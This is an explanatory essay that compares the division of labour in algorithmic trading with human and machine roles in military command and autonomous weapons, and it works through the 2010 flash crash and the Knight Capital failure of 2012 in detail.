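# Automated Execution and Human Strategy in Trading as a Model for Military Command

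## What trading firms automated, what they kept for people, and the comparison with war

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to place orders on financial markets. At a typical investment firm, people decide what the firm should own, and programs buy and sell, choosing the time, price and size of each order. People also set limits on what the programs may do and can switch them off. Since about 2015, several writers on military technology have compared this division of labour with a possible way of fighting in which weapons choose and attack targets without human approval, while commanders direct the campaign as a whole. Most of these writers take trading as a warning about fast machines that nobody can stop in time. It could also serve as a model, since people at a trading firm stay in charge of some decisions. Judging either claim requires knowing which decisions those are.

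### One order on its way to the market

A portfolio manager, who decides what a fund holds, might want 50,000 more shares of a company whose price is $40. A single $2 million order would probably push up the price the fund pays, so the firm buys the shares gradually. *The Anatomy of Trading Algorithms* (Beason and Wahal, 2020) describes the usual process. The manager enters the order in a system that tracks positions and cash and checks the order against the firm's own rules and the regulator's. The trading desk then sends it to a broker, which uses one of its execution algorithms to fill it. An execution algorithm is a program that takes a large order someone else has decided on, splits it into small orders, and times them. The large order is called the parent order, and each small order sent to the market is a child order.

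Before the program starts, the trader specifies the share, whether to buy or sell, how many, and when to begin and finish. The trader also sets a limit price, above which the program stops buying, and a volume cap, which holds it to a percentage of all trading in that share. With a limit of $41 and a cap of 5 percent, the program may buy up to 10,000 shares if 200,000 change hands in the next ten minutes, but it buys none if the price rises above $41. The choice of algorithm determines what the program aims for within those limits. One common type tries to match the day's volume-weighted average price, and another keeps to a steady percentage of the trading.

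After that point, machines make far more of the choices than people do. Beason and Wahal studied one large broker's records from 2012 to 2016, covering 961 institutions and about $675 billion of intended trades. The 2.3 million parent orders produced over 300 million child orders, or roughly 130 each. The average parent order was for $287,000 and ran for 84 minutes, so it produced a child order about every forty seconds. A person could approve orders at that pace only by doing nothing else, and a desk has many parent orders running at once. Firms automated this layer at least as much to save people's attention as to gain speed.

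Decisions made in the execution layer affect trading costs. Beason and Wahal found that child orders moved prices by 0.84 hundredths of a percent within ten seconds even when they were left waiting for a seller to accept their price, compared with 2.03 hundredths for orders that accepted the other side's price. Raising the proportion of these more aggressive orders by one standard deviation raised the expected cost of trading by 10 to 23 percent. Much of an execution algorithm's design also goes into concealment, a problem soldiers would recognize. Its child orders must contain enough noise that other traders can't infer the parent order, because institutions regard some of those traders as adversaries.

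Firms and exchanges also use controls to limit or halt trading. A pre-trade limit automatically checks an order before it reaches the market; a trader can override a soft block but not a hard one. A kill switch cancels the open orders of a firm or an algorithm and stops it from sending more. An exchange can also pause trading for everyone when prices move too far too fast, which is called a circuit breaker. Pre-trade limits and kill switches depend on each firm's diligence. *Equity Trading in the 21st Century*, a paper that the trading firm Knight Capital commissioned from outside authors, warned that thinly capitalised brokers can endanger the wider system when they let electronic traders into the market with too few real-time checks, and Knight itself later became the standard example of a firm without a working kill switch.

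### Programs that carry out a decision and programs that make one

High-frequency trading differs from using algorithms to execute a portfolio manager's orders, though the military comparison often merges the two. In high-frequency trading, programs decide what to buy and sell within fractions of a second, under rules and limits that people have set, and no portfolio manager has first decided to own anything. Fortune's *Reasons to fear Wall Street's high-tech traders* (2012) describes firms that move in and out of shares thousands of times a second. Beason and Wahal distinguish the two by motive. Electronic market makers, a large group among high-frequency traders, hope to profit from buying and quickly selling again, while an execution algorithm is used to build or get rid of a position. The two kinds of program trade with and against each other all day.

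The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If the manager's parent order was for 50,000 shares and the program has bought 500,000, anyone who can see both numbers knows there is an error. A high-frequency program has no parent order to check its trades against, so its supervisors must rely on its limits, its profit and loss, and a general sense of how it normally behaves.

Trading firms kept strategy for people on the execution desk, but only partly elsewhere. An essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly divides trading into strategy, matching and execution, and describes how computers took them over across three decades, starting with electronic price quotes in the 1970s. Computers first took over matching buyers with sellers and placing orders. Firms then hired scientists to build models that produced the strategy too. The essay describes today's trader as a "person who builds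 or configures machines that operate in the financial markets".

Weapons can be divided in the same way. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, has done the most of any writer to spread the comparison. In *Army of None* (Scharre, 2018) and a talk on the book at the Carnegie Council in May 2018, he separates weapons that go after a target chosen by a person from weapons that search for their own. With the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, a person chooses an enemy ship and the missile finds its way there, steering around defences that appear en route. The Israeli Harpy drone is launched without a specific target. It can search over hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours and attack the radars it finds, and the person launching it only has to think radars are likely to be in the area.

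The missile is the counterpart of an execution algorithm. The Harpy is closer to a high-frequency program because people choose the type of target, the area and the duration, and the machine does the rest. *Army of None* draws the same distinction in cyberspace. When the FBI took down Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers, it redirected them to friendly servers that automatically sent a stop command. People had made that decision and software carried it out, which Scharre calls "far different" from letting a program decide whether to counterattack.

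### Engagements, operations and strategy

Armed forces sort their decisions by level. An engagement is a single use of a weapon against a target or group of targets. Operational command means directing many engagements over days or weeks towards a campaign's aim. Strategy is deciding what the war is for and what a state will spend on it. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes command at any level as largely the work of turning a commander's intent into other people's actions. That part of command resembles the way a manager's order passes down through a trading firm.

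| In war | What it settles | Nearest layer in trading | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Aims of the war, means and risks a state accepts | A fund's mandate and the losses its owners will bear | A fund can sell up and leave; a state under attack cannot |
| Operational command | Many engagements over days or weeks | The portfolio manager's decisions; the trader's parent orders and settings | A parent order concerns one share and averages 84 minutes |
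| Engagement | One use of a weapon | A child order, or one high-frequency trade | A trader can often reverse a trade at a cost; nobody can reverse a death |
| Rules of engagement | When and at what forces may fire | Pre-trade limits | Limits are numbers; rules of engagement need interpreting |
| Order to cease fire | When to stop | Kill switch | Jamming may keep the order from arriving |

The comparison in the second row is the weakest. A parent order is narrower than an operation and closer to an instruction to destroy a named set of radars by nightfall. An operational commander has to weigh such tasks against each other and change them as the enemy reacts, so the job is closer to a portfolio manager's than a trader's. Anyone who proposes handing engagements to machines, as trading firms did with execution, therefore has to say which human job would remain.

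Trading and war also differ in how much a failed attempt wastes. A fund loses little when a child order goes unfilled, so a program can send out hundreds. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could fly over the horizon and search for Soviet ships, but withdrew it in the 1990s. Navy people told Scharre that a ship carries few such missiles, so an officer who doesn't know where the enemy is has little reason to fire one. Officers have much less reason to hold back drones that can return without attacking.

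### Loops, slack and accidents that belong to the system

Writers on autonomous weapons describe human control by the person's place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) gives the usual definitions. A person is in the loop when the machine stops after each task and waits for approval. A person is on the loop when the machine carries on unless someone intervenes. A person is out of the loop when nobody can supervise or intervene while the machine performs its task. A trader is in the loop for parent orders and, at the same time, on the loop for the child orders below them.

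Human supervision "on the loop" is less useful when there is less time to intervene. Scharre measures the risk by "damage potential", the harm a system can do between when it starts to fail and when someone corrects it. This grows with the danger of each action, the speed of the actions, the delay before anyone steps in, and the number of identical systems that share the fault. A weapon's ammunition limits the damage, as a firm's capital and credit do in trading. Scharre writes that giving a passenger a steering wheel at highway speed in dense traffic creates an illusion of control, and he puts human supervision of high-frequency trading in the same category.

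Scharre's explanation of why tested systems still fail comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow was concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled one, there is no slack, so one failure sets off the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow held that accidents in systems with both properties are "normal" in the sense that they follow from the design, however rare they may be. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the equipment faults, operator errors and design flaws were each minor and preventable, but nobody had foreseen the combination. On Apollo 13, the crew and ground control took 17 minutes, a long time on a trading floor or under missile attack, to find the source of their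 strange instrument readings, although the astronauts had heard the bang.

Markets fit the description well, because competing firms keep their programs secret from one another and the programs react to each other's orders immediately. Two programs were enough to push the price of a textbook on fly genetics to $23.6 million on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program always set its price at 1.27059 times the other's, while the other set its price at 0.9983 times the first's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.268, so a $100 book would reach $23.6 million in about 52 rounds. Neither program had malfunctioned, and each rule makes some sense by itself.

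With enough orders, even rare faults will occur. If a fault turns up once in a million child orders, the 300 million in Beason and Wahal's records would contain about 300 of them. The weakness of Perrow's thesis is that it gives no accident rate. Knowing that an accident will happen eventually is little help to a commander who has to decide about tonight. Nuclear power and space flight also both became safer after the disasters that Perrow studied. The thesis does support a preference for systems that fail slowly or in small pieces.

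### Who drew the comparison

The comparison had entered the debate on autonomous weapons by April 2015, when delegates met at the United Nations to discuss them. That week, Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* compared the danger of many autonomous weapons failing together to the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when prices fell very fast and soon largely recovered. It called the military version a "flash war", meaning escalation between automated systems faster than people can intervene. A companion piece, Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, told the story of the fly book and that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disbelieved a computer's report of five American missiles. Both articles argued for keeping a person in the loop as a "human circuit breaker".

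A year later, Scharre developed the argument using Perrow's theory and the point that military systems, like trading programs, face opponents who try to trick them. He proposed that people and machines work together, as they do with the C-RAM, a gun system that protects bases from rockets and mortar rounds. Its software tracks incoming fire and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft, and a person confirms each target before the gun fires. This is much stricter than at a trading firm, where nobody confirms child orders. Scharre used trading as an example of what to avoid and took his positive example from chess, where people paired with programs had beaten either alone.

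In 2018 he brought the warning to a wider public in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* and in his book, which has a part titled "Flash War". He repeated it in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He imagined fronts on which thousands of drones respond to each other while people act like a coach on the sidelines, able to change the general guidance but not to step into the play. He again used high-frequency trading as his example, and he expected such a change to take decades.

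Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton are less confident that people can act as the brake. Brown commands an infantry battalion, Gould was a quantitative analyst at an investment firm, and Hamilton has been a bond trader and an artilleryman. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* (2025), they call the crash a "compelling parallel" and argue that officers with minutes to respond will defer to the machine, so a person in the loop may only delay escalation. They propose a treaty requiring weapons to have automatic pauses like those the exchanges use. Part of their evidence is that human investors made the crash worse by selling. But those investors were trading, not supervising an algorithm, so their panic is weak evidence about whether a supervisor would have helped.

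### The claim that combat will outrun thought

The comparison with trading would matter little if battles kept to a human pace. John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, make the boldest claim that battles will become faster than that. Their article "On Hyperwar" appeared in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings* in July 2017. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) introduced the idea to the defence trade as autonomous swarms fighting on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks. A later extract from a book by Husain and Allen, *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, defines hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The US Air Force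 strategist John Boyd devised that cycle, and military thinkers have long held that the side which completes it faster and better has the advantage.

Allen and Husain argue that people need time and effort to make decisions and decide badly when tired, whereas software does not tire and can be copied cheaply, so it can make a practically unlimited number of decisions. In their view, a force with this capacity can gather many sensors and weapons at one point, strike, and scatter before a human staff has understood the first move. People would supply "broad, high-level inputs" and machines would make thousands of decisions without further human input. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power* (2018), they add that the speed comes from automated intelligence analysis and advice to commanders as well as from autonomous weapons.

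This resembles a trading desk but goes further, because Husain and Allen have machines doing the planning too, and they speak of tactical, operational and strategic decisions alike. In trading terms, the client would name a goal and the machine would pick the shares. Their case is a forecast, based on what the technology should make possible, by an AI executive and a general who sat on his company's board. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that AI cannot reliably replace people in understanding a strategic situation, and that its spread through all levels of warfare makes their part in such judgements more important. Both positions can hold if the need for speed leads commanders to let machines run single engagements while people still run the campaign. Trading looks like a precedent for that arrangement.

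### A warning and a model

The warning draws mainly on high-frequency programs that react to each other, while the model draws on the execution desk. The warning applies to war if opposing weapons would react to each other in the same way, with nobody able to stop them. The model applies if a commander can state a task so exactly that any departure by the machine is noticeable, and if someone can then stop the machine before it does much harm. An order to buy 50,000 shares at no more than $41 is that exact, but an order to hold a river crossing is not without a great deal of further instruction. The crash of 2010 involved both kinds of program at once, which is one reason writers treat the two arguments as one.

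Trading's record gives some support to both sides. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concluded that algorithms had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make unusual stress worse. The O'Reilly essay calls the computerisation of trading mostly positive and blames the worst financial disasters, such as the mortgage crisis of 2008, on human greed and misread risk. Keeping strategy for people doesn't guarantee good strategy. But the report's finding about stress is a concern for generals, because armies at war are under unusual stress most of the time.

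General records settle little here, and individual failures in markets and air defence are more instructive if we ask the same four questions about each. First, did the error arise in the person's instruction, in the program, in a limit that was badly set or missing, or in the interaction between programs that each worked as designed? Second, who could see the error, and did they recognise it as one? Third, did a person, an automatic limit or an outside authority stop it, or did it end only when the money or ammunition ran out? Fourth, how much harm did it do, and how much of that harm could be undone afterwards?

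## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes and made up most of the loss within half an hour. At the lowest point, the main indexes stood 9 to 10 percent below their opening level. Investors had worried all day about Greek government debt, but no news that afternoon could explain a collapse and immediate recovery. The standard account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets. The report traces the fall to one parent order, which an execution algorithm carried out exactly as its users had configured it to.

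### A sell order with one setting

The order was to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large US companies, or roughly $55,000 that day. It trades only electronically, on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. The seller was a mutual fund company that owned a large portfolio of shares. If prices kept falling, its profit on the futures would help offset its loss on the shares. The staff did not name the company, but Reuters later identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to Fortune (2015).

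People at the company decided to sell and chose the algorithm. They set it to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, with no condition on time or price. The earlier share-buying example had a limit price of $41, but this program would sell at any price.

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
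| 2:45:28 | With about 35,000 contracts sold, the exchange's software pauses E-mini trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon starts to recover |
| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes the order |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its price before the fall |

The same company had sold as many E-minis in a single day within the previous year. Its traders then entered some orders by hand and used several algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. They took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, an average of fewer than 250 a minute, whereas the program on 6 May averaged nearly 4,000 a minute.

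Algorithms did part of the selling both times, so the comparison is not simply between people and machines. The earlier algorithms had more conditions to meet, and the market was under less strain then. The comparison shows that the company knew a slower way to sell, but it gives much less evidence about whether human control of the orders made the earlier sale safe.

### How the selling fed on itself

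Tying sales to volume makes sense in ordinary conditions. Heavy trading usually means many people want to buy, so a large seller can sell more without pushing the price down. The rule fails when volume rises but the number of buyers willing to hold what they buy does not.

Suppose the market trades 100,000 contracts in one minute. The program sells 9,000 in the next. High-frequency firms buy many of these but don't want to hold them for long, so their programs resell them to each other within seconds. If this reselling doubles the market's volume to 200,000, the program sells 18,000 in the following minute, even though no new buyers have arrived who want to keep the contracts.

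A little algebra shows how much reselling it takes for the process to run away. Let B be the number of contracts that others would have traded in a minute anyway, and let k be the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands within the minute, counting the original sale. Total volume V in minute t is then

V(t) = B + 0.09 × k × V(t − 1)

If each contract changes hands once, volume settles about 10 percent above B. If each changes hands five times, it settles at about 1.8 times B. Above eleven times, 0.09 × k is greater than one, and volume keeps growing until the order runs out or somebody halts trading. The model is crude, since it holds B and k constant and ignores price. But it shows that a setting of 9 percent isn't enough by itself to make volume keep growing. The danger depends on k, which the fund company could neither control nor see.

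The staff found that high-frequency traders resold much of what they bought. In the 14 seconds before the pause, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their net holdings rose by only about 200.

These firms had little room to hold more. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, Journal of Finance, 2017) uses exchange records that identify the account on each side of every trade. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day but ended with about the same position they started with, it calls the 16 busiest High Frequency Traders and the slower ones Market Makers. The High Frequency Traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors trading to change their holdings sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought.

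Most of that difference went to a third group, which probably bought futures while selling the matching shares, to profit from the gap between the two prices. For a few minutes they bought what others were selling in the futures market, but their share sales spread the fall to the stock market.

By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds because the next trades would have set off a batch of automatic sell orders and pushed the price down more than six more index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise.

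As the price rose, the program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as it had sold during the fall. The pace of its selling therefore can't explain the fall by itself. Buyers were scarce at 2:45, but a few minutes later there were enough to absorb faster selling at higher prices.

### The second fall, in individual shares

The worst prices of the day occurred in individual shares, after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved beyond a set threshold, so that people could assess the situation before trading resumed. On 6 May, many of these pauses took effect at almost the same time.

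The people who had to decide whether to restart did not know what was going on. Firms told the staff they had wondered whether their price data was wrong, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, leaving them with one half of a position. Prices were falling in so many markets at once that some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms resumed trading with worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number stopped trading altogether. Others switched to trading by hand but could follow only some of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

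But sell orders kept arriving. Many were stop-loss orders from small investors, which instruct a broker to sell automatically if a share falls to a certain price. Once triggered, a standard stop-loss order sells at whatever price is available. For some shares, the only remaining offers to buy were "stub quotes", placeholders at about a cent that market makers post to satisfy a rule and never expect to honour. Accenture shares traded at one cent because sell orders were matched with these quotes.

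Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. The exchanges later cancelled these extreme trades, and regulators introduced circuit breakers for single shares. But in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), published twelve days after the crash, CFTC and SEC staff calculated that about 86 percent of securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price.

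### Did people make it worse?

The staff's findings only partly support the claim by Brown, Gould and Hamilton that human investors made the crash worse by selling. In the futures market, nobody at the fund company is known to have intervened. The small investors' sales did make the crash worse, but computers carried out many of them on instructions people had given beforehand.

The people who intervened during the crash were at trading firms, and they caused harm by refusing to buy. Some firms that usually fill small investors' orders from their own holdings also began sending those orders to the exchanges, where hardly any buyers remained. Each firm had good reason to be cautious, since continuing to buy on data it didn't trust could have ruined it in minutes. The caution was harmful because many firms made the same decision at once.

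People also helped to end the crash. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* describes how firms came to see the low prices as an opportunity and switched their systems back on. Shares took longer to recover than the five seconds the futures exchange had allowed, partly because people first had to satisfy themselves that the prices were real.

This evidence doesn't transfer easily to weapons, because whether a cautious human makes things worse depends on the situation the machine is in. A market needs somebody to keep buying, so a firm that stops out of caution adds to the damage. When two armed forces are close to war, a unit that stops firing out of caution usually removes a reason for the other side to fire. An air-defence battery protecting a city is more like the market, because a crew that shuts down its launchers when it doubts its radar leaves people exposed.

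### Objections to the staff's account

As soon as the report came out, CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, disputed its emphasis on a single seller. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million traded that day. The fund company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and it sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME Group also called the order a legitimate hedge and said that its own markets had functioned properly throughout, though it had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

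Its figures are hard to dispute, but they don't rule out the feedback. When volume is growing, 9 percent of the last minute's trading is a smaller percentage of the current minute's. If volume rises from 100,000 contracts in one minute to 200,000 in the next, the program sells 9,000 out of 200,000, which is 4.5 percent. A figure below 5 percent is therefore about what we would expect if the staff's account is right, although sell orders that found no buyer could also produce it. The figures are evidence against any account in which the fund company's sales pushed the price down directly and alone.

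Nanex, a company that sells market data, raised a different objection. It argued that the program never accepted a buyer's price and only posted offers for others to take, which would have pushed prices down much less. But according to a research review by Kirilenko and colleagues, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen examined Waddell & Reed's own trading records and found that half of the sell orders were market orders, which take the best price available.

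It is less clear how much the high-frequency firms contributed, and the best-known study of them changed its emphasis across revisions. In the May 2011 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses to the selling had made it worse. In the May 2014 draft, the researchers said the traders had contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. In the published version, they reported that the traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell.

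That last finding comes from comparing each second's change in the traders' holdings with changes in the price over the previous 20 seconds. For the 16 High Frequency Traders, the relationship during the fall was almost the same as on the three days before. It changed noticeably for the slower Market Makers, some of whom did not trade at all on 6 May.

High Frequency Traders can do damage without changing how they trade. On the three ordinary days, they made about 34 percent of the sales that accepted a buyer's price, but 55 percent of those among the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped. They routinely took the last good prices just before these disappeared, and they did much the same on 6 May. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell sharply, they also sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. This habit costs slower traders a little money on a calm day,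 but it uses up the remaining buyers when hardly any are left.

David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked for weakness in the market before the program started. They used the imbalance between buying and selling to estimate order-flow toxicity, the risk to a market maker of trading against better-informed traders, and found it abnormally high in the hours before the crash. This could explain why intermediaries backed away so quickly, and it fits the staff's description of a market already short of buyers. It doesn't identify what set off the fall at 2:41, since a market can stay fragile for hours without collapsing.

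Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the entire E-mini order book to the millisecond, including orders that never traded. They concluded that the data were consistent with the staff's explanation. They also compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when the exchange handled a record number of messages in a similarly tense market without a flash crash, so heavy message traffic alone is not enough to cause one. In their simulations, the risk of a crash depended on how many fast traders were taking others' offers relative to the number of slower investors. This agrees with the simple model above, in which the program becomes dangerous only when fast traders pass its contracts among themselves many times.

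Aldrich and colleagues question whether the five-second trading pause ended the crash. They noticed that reports of trades in the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 began arriving late just as the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the trades began to be labelled as late, and prices recovered almost immediately. Traders may have withdrawn because they distrusted their data and returned when they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been needed to correct the data. Still, the evidence for the usual claim that the pause ended the crash is mostly its timing.

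### Navinder Sarao

In April 2015 the US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London on a fairly small scale, alleging for the first time that manipulation had contributed to the crash. His program placed several large sell orders at different prices above the market and kept moving them with the market so that they were unlikely to trade. Because anyone could see the quantities on offer at the ten nearest prices, his orders made it look as if far more people wanted to sell than really did, an illegal practice called spoofing.

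The CFTC (2015) alleged that the program had run for over two hours immediately before the steep fall and had put close to $200 million of pressure on the price. According to the criminal complaint, which the brokerage Themis Trading quoted on its blog, Sarao's orders made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the E-mini book between 12:17 and 2:40 Eastern time. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a settlement with the CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010.

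None of this establishes that he caused the crash. The final order against him said only that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, which together with other events led to the fall. A commentary in FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* points out that he did the same thing repeatedly for years. That habit can't by itself explain why prices collapsed on one day.

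The timing also counts against the accusation. In its civil complaint, the CFTC (2015) stated that prices typically returned to their earlier level when Sarao switched the program off. On 6 May the program stopped at 2:40, and the price collapsed within about two minutes. If his orders had been the main source of downward pressure on the price, removing them should have eased it.

Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They found that sell orders had piled up in the hour before it, but only at prices well away from the market, and that imbalances that far away had almost no effect on later prices. They could not rule out that someone's algorithm was watching for such imbalances and drove other traders out. Sarao's orders were a real example of the trickery that Scharre expects automated weapons to face, but the crash is poor evidence of how much damage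 such trickery can do.

### What a supervisor could have seen

The fund company's mistake was in the instruction. Its program sold what it was instructed to sell, at the rate its users had chosen. A supervisor who compared the parent order with the sales would not have found the mistake, because that check reveals only departures from the instruction.

Everyone could see the price. A person watching the program had nine minutes of gradual decline and then about four minutes of collapse in which to decide that the order no longer made sense. That was enough time to stop the program, if the person had the authority to do so. A limit price would have stopped it without anyone watching. Stopping the program might not have prevented the crash, because the fund company accounted for only a small part of the selling in the final minutes.

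An army could make the same mistake by ordering an automated battery to fire in proportion to the hostile activity its sensors had counted in the previous minute. If the sensors also counted the enemy's replies to fire from the battery or a neighbouring unit, the rate of fire would climb even if no new enemy had arrived. An officer checking the battery's fire against its orders would find nothing wrong. Tying the rate to a measure that the battery's own fire can't inflate would help, as would a limit on shots per hour.

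Better settings at the fund company would have solved only part of the problem, because no firm was responsible for how the different firms' programs affected one another. The high-frequency firms' programs were behaving much as they did every day, so their supervisors would have seen little wrong until prices crossed the firms' own thresholds. The exchange could see every order in its own market, but it received child orders without the parent order behind them and did not run the stock markets where the second fall took place. Even with legal powers to demand records, the staffs of two regulators needed almost five months to work out how the events were connected.

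## Knight Capital, 1 August 2012: 45 minutes without a stop

On 1 August 2012, the US brokerage Knight Capital received 212 small orders from its customers. While processing them, its computers made more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million and needed a rescue within days. Unlike the fund company's program in the flash crash, which had followed its users' instructions, Knight's program bought and sold far more than anyone had ordered. It kept going long after people at the firm and the exchange had noticed the problem.

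The main official account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order settling charges against the firm. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings. At the time of the failure, Knight handled about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. The program at fault was a router called SMARS, which received parent orders from Knight's other systems and sent child orders to exchanges and other trading venues. SMARS handled about 1 percent of US share trading, or slightly more.

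### How filled orders kept trading

The New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August. The SEC had approved it only four weeks earlier. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), the exchange partly hoped to take business from Knight, so the firm had good reason to be ready on the first day. Knight wrote new code for the router.

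Knight intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers also reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. In the old code, "yes" switched on Power Peg, while in the new code it sent the order through the steps for the exchange's new programme.

Starting on 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the flag set to "yes", seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

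Power Peg had also stopped working properly. It originally used a counter that totalled the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, the function could no longer detect when an order was full.

Suppose a customer wants 500 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. The router should stop after five purchases, but without a working counter it keeps buying until somebody halts it. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but that information never reached the router. On average, each of the 212 parent orders led to about 19,000 trades totaling about 1.9 million shares.

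Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of them and was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, having sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy later. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. Its own orders pushed prices against it, and it eventually lost about 7 cents for every dollar of its combined positions.

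Knight could undo very little of this, because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *"Technology Issue" Roils Stock Market*. Gandel (2012) reported in *Trading plummets at Knight Capital* that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted shares at a discount and a group of investors put together $400 million to keep the firm in business. Knight merged with a competitor the following year.

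### Checks in the wrong place

Most of Knight's checks for mistaken orders came before the router. The 212 orders passed these checks because the orders were still correct at that point. The error began inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the market.

One control did keep the prices of child orders within 9.5 percent of the market price at the time the router received the parent order. But it didn't cover orders that, like these, arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction. Even where it applied, it could not catch a child order that was reasonable in price and wrong only because the router had already sent thousands like it.

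Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have caught the error. Knight's systems held both numbers, but the SEC names this comparison as a control that Knight lacked. The same comparison makes an execution algorithm easier to supervise than a high-frequency program.

Knight had reviewed its controls in 2011, when the SEC's rule on brokers' access to the market took effect. Staff mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. They didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

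### What people could see

The first warnings were 97 e-mails that one of Knight's systems sent to a group of employees from 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. They mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". A different set of orders, meant for trading before the opening, had triggered them. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Someone who did open one might not have been worried, since Knight had abandoned Power Peg nine years earlier and the message described it as disabled.

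When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account called the 33 Account. Knight used it to hold trades that its systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of any parent order, so the surplus shares belonged there. Because the account also held positions from several other sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

They were watching a screen called PMON, which showed positions but not the limits on them, so anyone using it had to know the limits already. It raised no alarms, and under heavy trading it fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's note to its clients, lists this reliance on human monitoring without automatic alerts among Knight's violations.

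*Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012) reported that exchange officials and some Knight employees saw the erratic orders within minutes and sent alarmed messages to Knight's managers. According to a press report quoted on the technology site Slashdot, the exchange first called at about 9:35 and had to call several times before deciding to shut the firm off.

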